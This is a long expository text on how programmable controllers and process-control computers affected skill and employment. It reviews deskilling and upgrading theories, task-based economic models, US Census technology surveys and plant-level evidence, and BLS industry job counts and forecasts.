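The sociologist Robert Blauner had described chemical control-room operators as workers who regained an overview of production. Braverman replied that learning to read a dial is no harder than learning to tell the time. He added that in June 1971 the top grade of chemical operator earned less on average than the lowest grade of maintenance mechanic. However, pay is an imperfect guide to skill because bargaining power and labour shortages also affect pay.

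Engineers take over the planning that other workers lose, but Braverman expected firms to divide up and cheapen engineering too. Engineers' salaries fell by a third relative to factory wages between 1929 and 1954. The economists who calculated this attributed it simply to the supply of engineers growing even faster than demand.

### The case for upgrading

Many of Braverman's critics argued that markets or unions can hold deskilling back, or that managers have several ways to design a job. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, went further and argued that skill levels may rise in the long run. In this reading of Marx, industry keeps changing its methods and so needs workers who can move between tasks, which pushes societies to expand education. Adler accepts that employers deskill some jobs because they are short-sighted or have the power to do so, but treats these cases as local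 and temporary.

Adler (1987) concluded in *Automation and skill*, from research in several countries, that automation generally enhances human skills where firms use it effectively. This conclusion depends on defining skill broadly enough to include responsibility. The pulp-mill operator's new job was probably an upgrade by that standard, but not by Braverman's. Shoshana Zuboff's work on computers in factories and offices belongs to the same school as Adler's.

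Extra duties cause the same difficulty. Cappelli, a management professor, studied job-evaluation scores for 56,000 production workers over eight years and found that requirements rose across the board, partly, it seemed, because firms added quality control and housekeeping to the remaining jobs. Braverman could reply that adding simple tasks to a job does not turn it into a craft.

Cappelli also points out that those who believe in upgrading tend to count how many people work in each occupation, while those who believe in deskilling tend to examine the content of particular jobs. Both can be right about the same firm. A design office may simplify its drafting jobs while replacing some of its draughtsmen with engineers, so that average skill rises. Naked Capitalism's *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (2019) argues that the usual comparison of white-collar with production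 workers has hidden substantial deskilling among production workers since the 1950s. A fair test therefore has to examine both the number and the content of jobs, separately for electricians, operators and engineers.

### The routine-task hypothesis

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed a theory of automation based on tasks. They call a task routine if a programmer can write explicit rules for it. Routine tasks can be mental or manual, and may take years to learn. As computing gets cheaper, firms use computers for more of these tasks. Work that computers complement, such as solving unfamiliar problems, designing things and managing people, then becomes more productive, and firms want more of it. Computers have little direct effect on manual work that is hard to reduce to rules, such as cleaning a building.

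Later economists pointed out that many routine jobs in factories and offices were in the middle of the wage range, so losing them leaves relatively more jobs at the top and the bottom. This is what economists mean by polarisation.

Each rung of a ladder program is an explicit rule, so sequencing and timing machines was routine in this sense. Most gauge reading was routine too, but tracing an unusual fault or freeing a jammed casting was not. The hypothesis therefore predicts fewer jobs that consist of switching and watching, and more engineering work. It also predicts that electricians lose the rewiring they did from a drawing but keep the work of diagnosing faults that nobody foresaw.

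*Rise of the Machines* (2015) adds a reason to expect skilled workers to lose tasks early. Its model separates how hard a task is to automate from how much training a person needs to do it. If two tasks are equally hard to automate, a firm starts with the one that needs more training, because that labour is more expensive. For example, if relay wiring and loading parts were equally hard to automate, a factory would automate the wiring first.

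The hypothesis depends on how researchers define routine. Before a computer took over setting the gas flow at Monsanto's ammonia plant, an observer might have called that task non-routine. If researchers label tasks only after machines have taken them over, no finding can count against the hypothesis. Autor, Levy and Murnane avoided this problem by using ratings from the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose analysts had scored jobs for other purposes.

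### Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model

None of these theories gives a way to work out the total number of jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, economists who have also estimated the effects of industrial robots, have developed a model for this since 2016. They treat production as a range of tasks. Machines can do some of them and only people can do the rest, and where both are able to do a task the firm uses whichever is cheaper. Automation then affects the demand for labour in three ways:

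1. **Displacement.** A machine takes over a task that people used to do. The firm needs less labour for the same output, and a smaller share of its income goes to wages.
2. **The productivity effect.** Production becomes cheaper. If the price falls, customers buy more, and the firm needs more labour for the tasks that people still do. Customers may also spend what they save on other products, which creates work elsewhere.
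3. **Reinstatement.** Firms create new tasks that people do better than machines. This raises the demand for labour and the share of income that goes to wages.

Suppose a product takes ten equally important tasks and people do six of them. In the simplest version of the model, wages are then 60 per cent of the value of output. If a machine takes over one of the six tasks, the wage share falls to 50 per cent. The value of output would then have to rise by a fifth, from 100 to 120, to keep the total wage bill at 60. If a new task for people later replaces one of the machines' tasks, the wage share returns to 60 per cent.

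The productivity effect is large only if the machine is much cheaper than the labour it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a machine that is barely cheaper a "so-so" technology. It displaces workers just as a better machine would but hardly lowers prices, so it is the most likely to reduce employment.

They also consider improvements to machines that already do a task, which they call a deepening of automation. These improvements lower costs without taking more tasks from people. Replacing a relay panel with a PLC comes close to this case for the operators of a transfer line, but it is displacement for the electricians who wired and repaired the panel.

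Writing ladder programs and looking after plant networks are examples of reinstatement. New work is common over long periods. Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020) report that more than 60 per cent of the jobs people did in 2018 had not yet been invented in 1940. The figure does not measure how much of the new work automation caused, or how much of it went to people who had lost tasks. The model also does not specify who gets a new task within a plant, which Braverman and his critics disagreed about.

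### How much output has to grow

A simple formula connects these effects to the number of jobs:

**Employment = labour per unit × output**

Displacement lowers the labour needed per unit, reinstatement raises it, and the productivity effect raises output. For example, a factory employs 100 workers to make 1,000 units a day. If new controllers cut labour per unit by 20 per cent, from 0.1 workers to 0.08, the factory needs 80 workers to make the same output. To keep all 100, it would have to make 1,250 units a day (100 ÷ 0.08), 25 per cent more than before.

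Customers will buy 25 per cent more only if the price falls far enough and they respond strongly enough. Suppose the controllers cost nothing and the firm passes on everything it saves. If wages are 30 per cent of its costs, a 20 per cent cut in labour lowers costs, and therefore the price, by only 6 per cent. For the firm to keep every job, each 1 per cent off the price would have to raise sales by about 4.2 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other wage shares. The last column assumes that each 1 per cent off the price raises sales by only 1 per cent.

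| Wages as a share of costs | Price cut | Rise in sales needed per 1% off the price to keep 100 jobs | Jobs left if sales rise 1% per 1% off the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1.25% | 96 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 88 |
| 30% | 6% | 4.2% | 85 |
| 10% | 2% | 12.5% | 82 |

If customers were more responsive, and each 1 per cent off the price added 2 per cent to sales, the price would have to fall by 12.5 per cent, about twice the cut that labour savings could pay for in the factory with a 30 per cent wage share.

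Other savings make it easier for sales growth to preserve jobs. If the controllers also saved materials and energy worth another 9 per cent of costs, the price could fall by 15 per cent, and sales would have to rise by only 1.7 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in price. Less downtime also lowers costs, but it lets the same crew make more units a day, so labour per unit falls further and output has to grow by more than 25 per cent to keep the same number of jobs.

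The effect on jobs also depends on whether one counts them in a single factory or across competing factories. A factory that automates may keep all its workers by winning customers from competitors, which then lose workers. A factory that keeps its relay panels may need as much labour per unit as before but lose customers. For this reason, a 1987 National Academies panel argued that an American economy open to trade had to adopt new technology quickly for employment and wages to grow.

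Braverman applied the same arithmetic to the whole country. Goods-producing industries employed roughly 45 to 50 per cent of American non-farm workers until 1920, because output grew about as fast as productivity. By 1970 their share had fallen to 33 per cent, although the number of workers had continued to rise.

### Managerial choice

Some researchers expect no general trend, because managers have a lot of freedom in how they use a machine and local conditions vary, so the effects on work differ from firm to firm and country to country. Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, call this the contextualist hypothesis. Cappelli lists labour costs and employees' bargaining power among the conditions that matter. He cites Maryellen Kelley's research on programmable automation, the 1980s umbrella term for computer-controlled production equipment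 such as PLCs, robots and NC machine tools. Kelley found that the same technology could have very different effects on skill in different plants, depending on factors such as the strength of the union. The National Academies' *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017) likewise rejects the idea that technology has unavoidable, predetermined effects on society.

Differences between plants are not enough to confirm the managerial-choice view. Adler and Borys point out that competition may be pushing all firms towards one efficient way of using a machine, with some slower to get there. They tested for a trend with 1980 census data on 20.3 million manufacturing employees. Jobs in industries with more equipment per worker were more demanding in some respects and less so in others. When they weighted each kind of demand by its effect on wages, the net result was slight upgrading. This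 is only weak evidence against managerial choice, because the study compared industries in a single year and its measure of equipment covered far more than controllers.

The table below applies each theory to a plant that installs PLCs or a distributed control system. Some predictions are the theorists' own, and the others follow from their reasoning.

| Theory | Electricians | Machine operators | Control-room operators | Engineers | Finding that would count against it |
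|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright's hump | A few need training in electronics | Little change where a relay panel ran the machine; less skill where a person guided it | Less skill once the plant corrects itself | No clear prediction | Operators of self-correcting equipment need more training than the operators before them |
| Braverman: planning separated from doing | Lose programming to office staff; repairs become module swaps | Less skill and lower pay | Watch dials for modest pay | Gain planning work, which firms later divide and cheapen | Firms commonly let shop-floor workers program without pressure from a union |
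| Adler: long-run upgrading | Learn electronics and programming | Broader duties and more training | More conceptual work and responsibility | More demand for them | Skill needs are still lower decades after adoption |
| Routine-task hypothesis | Lose rewiring; keep unusual faults | Fewer jobs in switching and watching; awkward manual work stays | Fewer jobs, mainly for handling abnormal situations | More demand for them | Tasks rated routine in advance outlast non-routine ones as computing gets cheaper |
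| Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model | Fewer hours per machine; total depends on output and new tasks | Little displacement where a relay panel ran the machine; elsewhere, fewer jobs unless output grows enough | Fewer per unit of output; total depends on demand | Gain if they get the new tasks | Wages keep their share of income in industries that automate heavily and create few new tasks |
| Managerial choice | Program in some plants and not in others | Varies by plant | Varies by plant | Varies with how much programming they keep | Plants with different unions, owners and countries divide the work in the same way |

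## Plant surveys: how far PLCs spread and how adopting plants fared

In the autumn of 1988 the US Census Bureau asked 10,526 factories which of 17 advanced technologies, including programmable controllers, they used. It repeated this Survey of Manufacturing Technology in 1993. Economists matched the replies to the bureau's records of each plant's employment, wages and output, which let them compare what happened to jobs at plants with and without controllers.

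The Defense Department paid part of the survey's cost because it wanted to know how quickly new equipment was spreading, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's project description, *Manufacturing Technology Survey*. The law required firms to reply. Dunne (1991), in *Technology Usage in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, counts 9,682 replies and only 121 refusals in the first round. The other plants had closed or the bureau could not find them. In 1993 the bureau sampled 8,336 plants and got usable answers from 8,016.

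The bureau's definition of a programmable controller fits a PLC, but it recorded only whether a plant had one, so a factory trying out a single PLC counted the same as one that ran every line with them.

The sample represented 39,556 plants in 1988 and 42,991 in 1993, all with at least 20 workers, in five industries: fabricated metal products, industrial machinery and computers, electrical and electronic equipment, transportation equipment, and instruments. According to Beede and Young's *Patterns of Advanced Technology Adoption and Manufacturing Performance* (1995), these industries accounted for more than 40 per cent of American manufacturing employment. The bureau left out food, paper, chemicals, oil refining and steel, so the survey provides no evidence on distributed control systems in the process industries.

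### How many plants had a PLC

The share of the plants using PLCs was 32.1 per cent in 1988 and 30.4 per cent in 1993. *The Effect of Technology Use on Productivity Growth* (McGuckin, Streitwieser and Doms, 1996) gives the rates for each industry.

| Industry | Plants in 1993 | Used PLCs in 1988 | Used PLCs in 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated metal products | 13,190 | 26.8% | 30.2% |
| Industrial machinery and computers | 14,231 | 33.9% | 29.0% |
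| Electrical and electronic equipment | 7,472 | 38.0% | 30.7% |
| Transportation equipment | 4,110 | 32.0% | 30.7% |
| Instruments | 3,988 | 32.7% | 29.8% |
| All five | 42,991 | 32.1% | 30.4% |

Almost twenty years after car plants installed the first PLCs, about two-thirds of these factories did not report having one. Even in transportation equipment, the industry that includes the car plants, PLC use was only average. But that industry also includes boatyards, and a boatyard with 25 workers counts as much in these percentages as a transmission plant with thousands.

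Dunne found that larger plants were more likely to use each of the 17 technologies, including PLCs. About 30 per cent of plants with 20 to 99 workers used none of the 17, and 13 per cent used five or more. Among plants with more than 500 workers, 1.5 per cent used none and 79 per cent used five or more. The gap was as wide in 1993. Gale, in *Rural Manufacturing on the Crest of the Wave*, calculated that the smallest plants then used 2.4 of the technologies on average, medium-sized plants 4.8 and the largest about 8. Rural plants used about as many as urban plants of the same size. Because PLCs were more common in large plants, the share of workers whose plant had one must have been well above the 30 per cent of plants that did.

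Over the same five years, computers spread much faster in these firms' drawing offices than on their production lines. The share of plants using computer-aided design rose from 39.0 to 58.8 per cent, and the share using local networks for technical data rose from 18.9 to 29.3 per cent. Use of numerical control (NC) rose more slowly, from 41.4 to 46.9 per cent. The share of plants using computers to control the factory floor fell slightly, from 27.3 to 26.9 per cent, and robots stayed rare.

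### Why the share stopped rising

The true fall in PLC use may have been larger than the published one. Dunne reports that 23.7 per cent of plants in 1988 used none of the technologies, while McGuckin and colleagues report that 68.4 per cent used at least one. These shares add up to 92 per cent, almost exactly the response rate, so the bureau probably included plants that did not reply in its total. Among plants that did reply, PLC use in 1988 would have been about 35 per cent. The corresponding shares for 1993 add up to almost 100 per cent.

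In either case, plants were often adding and dropping technologies even though the overall percentage was stable. McGuckin and colleagues traced about 1,700 plants that answered both surveys. Over the five years, the average plant added roughly 2.3 technologies and dropped 1.8, a net gain of only about half a technology. They suggest that plants try out a technology, then either buy more of it or give it up.

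They also warn that some of this movement is noise, and much of it probably is. Plants that reported 13 or more technologies in 1988 had a 92 per cent chance of reporting fewer than 13 in 1993. It is hard to believe that nearly all of the country's most automated factories were removing equipment. More likely, different managers filled in the two forms and interpreted the categories differently. A plant that ticked nearly every box in 1988 had little room to report more in 1993, so inconsistent answers would mostly lower its count.

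Controllers may also have disappeared from the count because they were built into other machines. Dunne and Troske (2004), in *Technology Adoption and Workforce Skill in U.S. Manufacturing Plants*, offer this explanation for factory-floor computers, which about 18 per cent of plants seemed to abandon between the surveys. A plant could replace a separate computer with machinery that had a built-in controller, and would then stop reporting the computer. The same could easily happen with PLCs, since a manager who buys a packing machine with a PLC in its cabinet may not think to report the PLC. Computer-controlled machine tools also do some work that a plant might earlier have given to an NC machine with a separate PLC.

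It is also possible that most plants with a use for a PLC already had one by 1988. A workshop where machinists operate lathes by hand, for example, has no relay panel for a PLC to replace. For the six technologies Dunne studied most closely, 20 to 40 per cent of plants said the technology did not suit their kind of production. PLCs were not among the six, but the figure for them may well have been similar.

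The most plausible explanations for the plateau are that the surveys undercounted built-in controllers and that plants had limited need for separate ones, though nobody measured either directly. If undercounting was common, the 30 per cent figure understates the share of plants using a PLC. New factories do not explain the plateau. The number of instrument plants grew by more than a third between the surveys, far faster than in the other industries, yet technology use there changed in much the same way as elsewhere.

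McGuckin and colleagues compare their results with a 1995 study by the Canadian researchers Joanne Johnson, John Baldwin and Brent Diverty, which found a broadly similar pattern. The study divided technologies into labour-saving and "labour-enhancing" kinds and found that the labour-enhancing kind had spread further. It put communication and control equipment, the survey's category for PLCs, in the labour-enhancing group. That label fits an engineer who writes ladder programs better than an electrician who used to rewire panels, and it classifies equipment without measuring what happened to jobs.

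### Jobs, pay and productivity at plants with PLCs

Most early studies of the survey only counted how many of the 17 technologies a plant had. Beede and Young, economists at the US Commerce Department, instead compared plants that used a particular combination of technologies with plants that used none of the 17, adjusting for size, age, industry, region, equipment per worker and the price of the product. Between 1982 and 1987, employment at plants whose only advanced technology was the PLC grew by 12 percentage points more than at similar plants with no advanced technology.

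Beede and Young (1996), in a fuller report with the same title, give the details behind this figure, which is based on just 99 plants. Production workers account for most of the difference. Their numbers grew 14.5 percentage points faster, while those of other staff grew 7 points faster, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In 1987 production workers at the same plants earned 5 per cent more than those at plants with no advanced technology, and value added per worker (the value of output minus bought-in materials and parts, divided by the number of workers) was 7 per cent higher, but these differences could also be due to chance.

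The table gives their results for several combinations that include PLCs. An asterisk marks a difference that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. "Factory computers" are computers used for control on the factory floor.

| Technologies used | Plants in the jobs comparison | Employment growth, 1982–87, in points | Value added per worker, 1987 | Production workers' earnings, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
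| PLCs only | 99 | +12.0* | +7% | +5% |
| PLCs and NC | 77 | +10.6* | +9% | +11%* |
| PLCs and computer-aided design | 51 | −4.6 | +25%* | +16%* |
| PLCs and factory computers | 50 | −4.4 | +15%* | +1% |
| PLCs, NC and factory computers | 49 | −6.9 | +24%* | +13%* |
| PLCs, NC, factory computers and computer-aided design | 66 | +14.7* | +7% | +2% |
| Seven or more of any kind | 1,541 | +9.4* | +19%* | +15%* |

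In the first six rows, the combinations with clearly faster job growth are not the ones with clearly higher productivity. Plants that used PLCs with computer-aided design were a quarter more productive than plants with no advanced technology, but their production workforce grew 13 points less. Someone could cite the first row to argue that controllers create jobs, or the third to argue the reverse.

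Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Beede and Young tested 67 combinations, so about three should have been significant at the 5% level by chance, but fifteen were for total employment. Any one of those fifteen results could still be due to chance.

PLC-only plants were also unusual, making up 1.4 per cent of the plants in the comparison. About a third of all plants used PLCs, so fewer than one PLC user in twenty belonged to this group. Dunne found that PLCs went together with nearly every other technology on the list and called them building blocks, since a robot, for example, may need a PLC to run it. The 12-point figure is the survey's closest approximation to an effect of PLCs alone, but it comes from plants that did not use them in the typical way.

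Beede and Young adjusted for the growth of each plant's output, so the 12-point gap is between plants whose output grew equally fast. The extra jobs therefore cannot have come from lower prices and higher sales. Taken literally, the result means that plants with PLCs came to need more labour per unit of output than plants with no advanced technology, which is the opposite of displacement.

It is difficult to see why replacing relays would have this effect. Some of the plants may have started making parts they used to buy, which takes more workers for the same sales. Errors in the output records could also be responsible, because an adjustment based on faulty figures would leave some of the jobs that came with higher sales credited to the PLC. Either would be a reason not to read the 12 points as jobs that PLCs created.

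### Cause or selection

Even a reliable difference between adopters and other plants may have a cause other than the technology. Well-managed plants may buy new equipment and also win more orders, pay better and hire more people. In that case, they would have outgrown their rivals even without the equipment. Economists call this selection, because plants choose whether to adopt.

The first difficulty is timing. In 1988 the bureau did not ask plants when they had installed their technologies, and Beede and Young measured job growth from 1982 to 1987. Some of the 99 plants may have bought their PLCs in 1987 with the profits of five good years, in which case the growth would have caused the purchase.

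Adopters also had advantages that predated much of the equipment. Dunne compared plants' technology use in 1988 with their parent companies' research and development spending in 1974. Plants whose parent companies had spent more relative to sales were more likely to use each of the 17 technologies, and the link was statistically significant for 13 of them. Gale found that plants belonging to firms with several sites used 4.8 technologies on average, compared with 2.7 for single-plant firms. Gale adds that size and technology may influence each other, since innovative plants may be the ones that grow large.

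A brief endnote by Dunne seems to contradict the 12-point figure. In census records from 1972 to 1982, Dunne found that employment growth was "relatively uncorrelated" with technology use, but growth in the value of plants' buildings and equipment was closely linked to it. Technology users were apparently expanding more by buying machinery than by hiring.

The two findings may be compatible, because Dunne's check was preliminary and does not seem to have adjusted for other differences between plants. Large plants used more technology but grew more slowly. Beede and Young estimated that plants with 2,500 or more workers grew 23 points less over five years than otherwise similar plants with fewer than 100. If technology users had a modest advantage over other plants of the same size, the slower growth of large plants could cancel it out in a comparison that did not adjust for size.

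McGuckin and colleagues tested for selection most directly, though they measured productivity instead of jobs. In 1993, plants that used the technologies were more productive at every level of use. Value added per worker was about 5 per cent higher at plants with one or two technologies than at plants with none, and 23 per cent higher at plants with 13 or more. These figures take account of plant size, age, industry and equipment per worker.

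They then compared each plant with itself five years earlier, which removes the effect of anything about the plant that did not change, such as a good location or a manager who stayed. Plants that added technologies did not improve faster than the others, although they should have if technology raises productivity. Productivity grew 11.2 per cent at plants that moved into a higher class of technology use, 11.4 per cent at plants that stayed where they were, and 13.6 per cent at plants that moved down. Plants that used no advanced technology in either year improved most, by 21 per cent.

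This result weakened when McGuckin and colleagues allowed for each plant's starting productivity, since plants that start very high or low tend to move back towards the average. After this adjustment, each extra technology was associated with 0.7 per cent more productivity growth over the five years, an estimate only just distinguishable from chance. They concluded that technology may help somewhat, but that the gap exists mainly because good performers are more likely to adopt it.

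This is good evidence of selection, but it does not show that the technology had no effect. The records of which technologies plants added and dropped were full of errors, as the implausible number of drops suggests, and such errors make a real effect look smaller. Five years may also be too short for a plant to learn to use new equipment well. And McGuckin and colleagues counted technologies of all kinds equally, giving a PLC the same weight as a laser or a drafting program.

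### Higher wages and better-educated workers

Selection also complicates the evidence on pay. Timothy Dunne and James Schmitz estimated in 1995 that plants with six or more of the technologies paid production workers about 16 per cent more than otherwise similar plants, and other staff about 8 per cent more. Operating advanced equipment may make people more valuable, or these plants may have employed people who would have earned more anywhere.

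Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske investigated this in *Workers, Wages, and Technology* (1997) by linking the survey to individual workers' answers in the 1990 population census. Plants with more technologies employed better-educated people. Beede and Young report that, in an earlier version of the study, accounting for workers' education and occupation reduced the wage advantage but did not remove it. Part of the higher pay therefore went to qualifications that workers had brought with them. The rest could be a reward for using the technology or for abilities the census did not record.

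Their study also followed plants from 1977 to 1992. As Dunne and Troske summarise it, plants that adopted more of the technologies did not raise the skill of their workforce more than other plants, but plants that spent a larger share of their investment on computers did. Lucy Chennells and John Van Reenen found a similar pattern in Britain in 1997. Workplaces with new computer technology paid more, but introducing the technology raised wages only modestly. They thought the adopters probably employed abler people. Their data cover computer technology in general, so they give no British figure for PLCs.

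The finding that skill did not rise is less relevant to Braverman's or Adler's predictions than it may appear. In their later analysis, Dunne and Troske measure skill by the share of a plant's payroll that goes to non-production workers, who include engineers and managers but also clerks, guards and janitors. The American census counts both maintenance electricians and machine operators as production workers. If a plant trained its electricians to program PLCs, or took programming away from them and gave it to an engineer it already employed, this measure would barely change.

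Dunne and Troske also studied employment in 1,889 plants over a longer period, from 1987 to 1997. Plants that adopted computer-aided design grew faster than the others, as did plants that adopted networks for technical data. Plants that put computers on the factory floor did not clearly grow faster. Dunne and Troske did not analyse PLCs, and factory-floor computers are the closest technology they covered. They caution that better-managed plants may both adopt technology and grow.

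Knowing when each plant adopted makes it easier to separate cause from selection. Siegel (1999), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change*, had this information for 79 manufacturers on Long Island, New York, and data on their workforces before and after they installed any of 12 technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Siegel first analysed why firms adopted, then estimated how they changed their workforces. By Dunne and Troske's account, skill rose most where firms installed technologies that made production more efficient, a more positive result than in the national studies. But the sample was small and local, and the firms chose when to adopt.

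### Two plants and an industry

Even if economists solved the selection problem and showed that a technology caused adopters to grow faster than other plants, they would still not know whether it raised or lowered the number of jobs in the industry.

Suppose two competing factories each employ 100 workers. One installs controllers that cut its labour per unit by 20 per cent, and it lowers its price. It wins enough orders to grow to 105 workers, while its rival loses orders and shrinks to 85. Employment growth is 20 percentage points higher at the adopter than at its rival, but the two factories together have gone from 200 jobs to 190.

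With 105 workers the adopter can make about 1,310 units a day, and with 85 the rival can make 850. Their combined output rises from 2,000 to about 2,160, so the industry produces 8 per cent more with 5 per cent fewer people. An economist who compared only the number of jobs would credit the controllers with 20 percentage points of job growth. An economist who adjusted for output, as Beede and Young did, would find that the adopter now needed a fifth less labour per unit. Both findings would be correct for the adopter, but neither shows that the industry lost ten jobs.

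The same 20-point gap is compatible with very different totals:

| Adopter's workers (100 at the start) | Rival's workers (100 at the start) | Adopter's advantage | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 85 | 20 points | −10 |
| 120 | 100 | 20 points | +20 |
| 90 | 70 | 20 points | −40 |

In the last row, even the adopter cuts jobs, yet it still does better than the non-adopter. Finding out which row is closest to what happened requires counting jobs across whole industries.

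Closures widen the gap between job growth at individual plants and job growth across an industry. Beede and Young could measure growth only at plants that were open in both 1982 and 1987, and Dunne's endnote also covers only surviving plants. Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Mark Roberts found in 1994 that plants with more of the technologies were less likely to close, so many of the missing plants probably had little technology. If a third factory with 100 workers had lost all its orders to the adopter and shut down, the industry would have lost 110 jobs, but the surviving factories would still show a 20-point advantage for controllers.

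## Employment statistics: industries, regions and occupations

Unlike surveys of surviving factories, industry-wide job counts include the plants that lost orders or closed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published such counts for most of the past century. From the mid-1950s it also sent researchers into plants to see how automation was changing the work.

*Outlook for computer process control* (Herman, Ball and Lyon, 1970), a study for the Bureau, covers the use of process-control computers in six industries, including steel and oil refining. One of its cases is the operator of a catalytic cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. The computer changed this operator's job in ways that a count of operators would not show. Before it arrived, the operator adjusted automatic controllers by hand from a console and watched the data-logging equipment. Afterwards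 the computer ran much of the process and kept the log, while the operator still did some of the controlling and could take over any part of the unit in an emergency.

### Crews at refineries, pipelines and power stations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological Change and its Labor Impact in Five Energy Industries* (1979) reports that about a quarter of American refineries, with more than two-thirds of national capacity, used digital computers to monitor or control their processes. At one that the Bureau's staff visited, a computer read over 1,000 instruments. One technician in a modern plant of this kind could replace three or four technicians or operators in an older plant where people still tested samples and wrote down readings.

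| Equipment | Older arrangement | Newer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery handling 100,000 barrels a day | Almost 1,000 workers in the 1950s; about 700 after modernisation | 300 to 350 workers in a new refinery |
| One processing unit of the same capacity | Three operators and a maintenance worker | Two "running operators" who also do repairs |
| Pipeline pumping station | One person on each of three shifts | Nobody on site; a dispatcher at headquarters runs it |
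| Steam power stations, per 1,000 megawatts | 306 operating and maintenance workers in 1960 | 122 in 1976 |
| One hydroelectric station of 225 megawatts | Not given | Security guards only; operators control it from 8 miles away |

Controllers account for only part of these reductions. Refineries were also merging their maintenance crafts, so a boilermaker might also learn pipefitting. About a quarter of 104 refineries had such a scheme in 1976, twice as many as in 1965. Others hired outside firms for repairs. A refinery that had employed two maintenance workers for every operator might now employ one for every two operators, not counting the contractors' staff. If a pipefitter moved to a contractor and kept repairing the same pipes, the statistics would show one fewer refinery job.

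Larger generators explain much of the fall at power stations. At one station, a control-room crew of four ran two 175-megawatt units, while another crew of four ran a single 850-megawatt unit, with 2.4 times the capacity of the two smaller units combined.

Pipelines are the clearest case of remote control replacing people, because an unattended pumping station needs no shift workers. But computers do not explain the timing of the job losses well. Pipeline employment fell by 3.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1967 and by only 1.4 per cent a year over the next decade, yet in 1971 only 22 per cent of pipeline companies collected data through on-line computers, and 9 per cent used them for control. Older relay-based remote controls may explain some of the early losses. Wider pipes also reduced the labour needed for a given volume. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a pipeline's capacity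 rises with its diameter to the power of 2.65, so a 48-inch pipe carries about 2.1 times as much as a 36-inch one, with little or no additional labour.

### Three industries with different results

All three industries installed control computers in the 1960s and 1970s, but their employment moved in different directions. The growth rates below are annual averages for 1960 to 1977, except the rate for refining output, which covers 1960 to 1976.

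| Industry | Output | Output per hour worked | Jobs | Jobs in 1977 | Bureau's forecast for 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refining | +2.9% | +4.3% | −0.3% | 160,300 | 137,000 |
| Oil pipelines | +5.9% | +7.9% | −2.0% | 16,600 | about 17,000 |
| Electricity and gas | +5.9% | +4.6% | +1.2% | 673,000 | about 712,000 |

Output grew equally fast in pipelines and in electricity and gas, but pipelines lost jobs because labour per unit of output fell faster than output rose. At the rates in the table, pipelines carried about 2.6 times as much in 1977 as in 1960 with 28 per cent fewer people, so each unit of traffic needed little more than a quarter of the labour.

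Employment can rise while computer control spreads, as it did in oil refining. The industry reached a low of 145,000 jobs in 1969 and then added about 15,000 by 1977, most of them after 1973. Rules on sulphur and lead required refineries to process oil further, which took more labour. Federal incentives for small refineries also raised employment. Companies built 28 new refineries between 1974 and 1977, 19 of them with a capacity of less than 10,000 barrels a day. Small refineries need more workers per barrel because even the smallest needs a minimum staff.

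In refining, higher demand from lower prices could do little to offset the jobs lost to labour savings. Labour costs fell from 34 per cent of the value of the product in 1960 to less than 13 per cent in 1975. At 13 per cent, a refinery that saved a fifth of its labour could cut its price by only 2.6 per cent.

### What happened to the forecasts

The Bureau's forecast implied that refining employment would fall by 14.5 per cent between 1977 and 1985. Government payroll figures for petroleum and coal products, a slightly wider industry, show a fall from about 202,000 to 179,000 jobs, or roughly 11 per cent. The forecast was close, but government policy strongly affected the outcome. In 1981 the federal government ended oil price controls, along with a scheme that had favoured small refineries, and many of these refineries soon closed.

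Refineries kept closing for decades, and the number in the United States fell from more than 300 in the early 1980s to about 130 in 2024, though total capacity was near 18 million barrels a day at both dates. Refineries now employ fewer than half as many people as in 1977. Better control surely helped the remaining refineries run larger plants with smaller crews, but controllers did not cause every job loss at the refineries that closed.

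The Bureau expected pipeline employment to stop falling, and it did. The industry had roughly 19,000 workers in 1985, somewhat more than the Bureau had forecast.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast for electricity and gas was too low. The Bureau expected employment there to grow by less than 6 per cent in eight years, but in a wider group of utilities that includes water and sanitation, it grew by about a tenth between 1980 and 1985. Nuclear power is one likely reason. A nuclear plant that the Bureau visited had seven or eight people in each control-room crew, compared with four at the fossil-fuel station. The bulletin is dated April 1979, a few days after the accident at Three Mile Island, which led regulators to demand more staff and training at every nuclear plant.

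Utilities did cut jobs later, from about 740,000 in 1990 to 550,000 in 2010, and their employment has changed little since. By 2010 several states had opened electricity generation to competition, and companies were replacing coal plants with gas plants. Gas plants already needed the fewest workers per megawatt of any kind of thermal plant in the 1970s, partly because they have no coal to move or ash to clear.

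The number of people who operate power stations or dispatch electricity has kept falling, from roughly 60,000 in 2012 to under 50,000 a decade later. In 1979 the Bureau predicted that the number of plant operators would fall. One would also expect a fall as coal stations closed, with or without better controls.

### The 1984 forecast for factories

In *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment predicted that job change from programmable automation "will not be precipitous". It expected the new equipment to reduce the number of manufacturing jobs but not necessarily to cause significant national unemployment in the 1980s or 1990s.

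The agency gave several reasons. Changes in what customers bought, and from which country, affected employment far more than production technology did. Firms also tended to automate during expansions, when they could shrink a department by not replacing people who left. New machines spread slowly, with numerically controlled tools rising from 0.5 per cent of the machine tools in American metalworking in 1968 to only 4.7 per cent in 1983. Finally, the labour force was growing more slowly, so the economy needed fewer new jobs to keep everyone in work. Using a New York University model, Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin reached a similar conclusion about unemployment, provided that workers could move to growing occupations and industries.

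The forecast held for the period it covered. American unemployment fell from 7.5 per cent in 1984 to 4 per cent in 2000, and manufacturing employment declined only slightly over those years, then dropped steeply after 2000.

| Year | US manufacturing employees |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 19.4 million |
| 1984 | 17.9 million |
| 2000 | 17.3 million |
| 2010 | 11.5 million |
| 2024 | 12.8 million |

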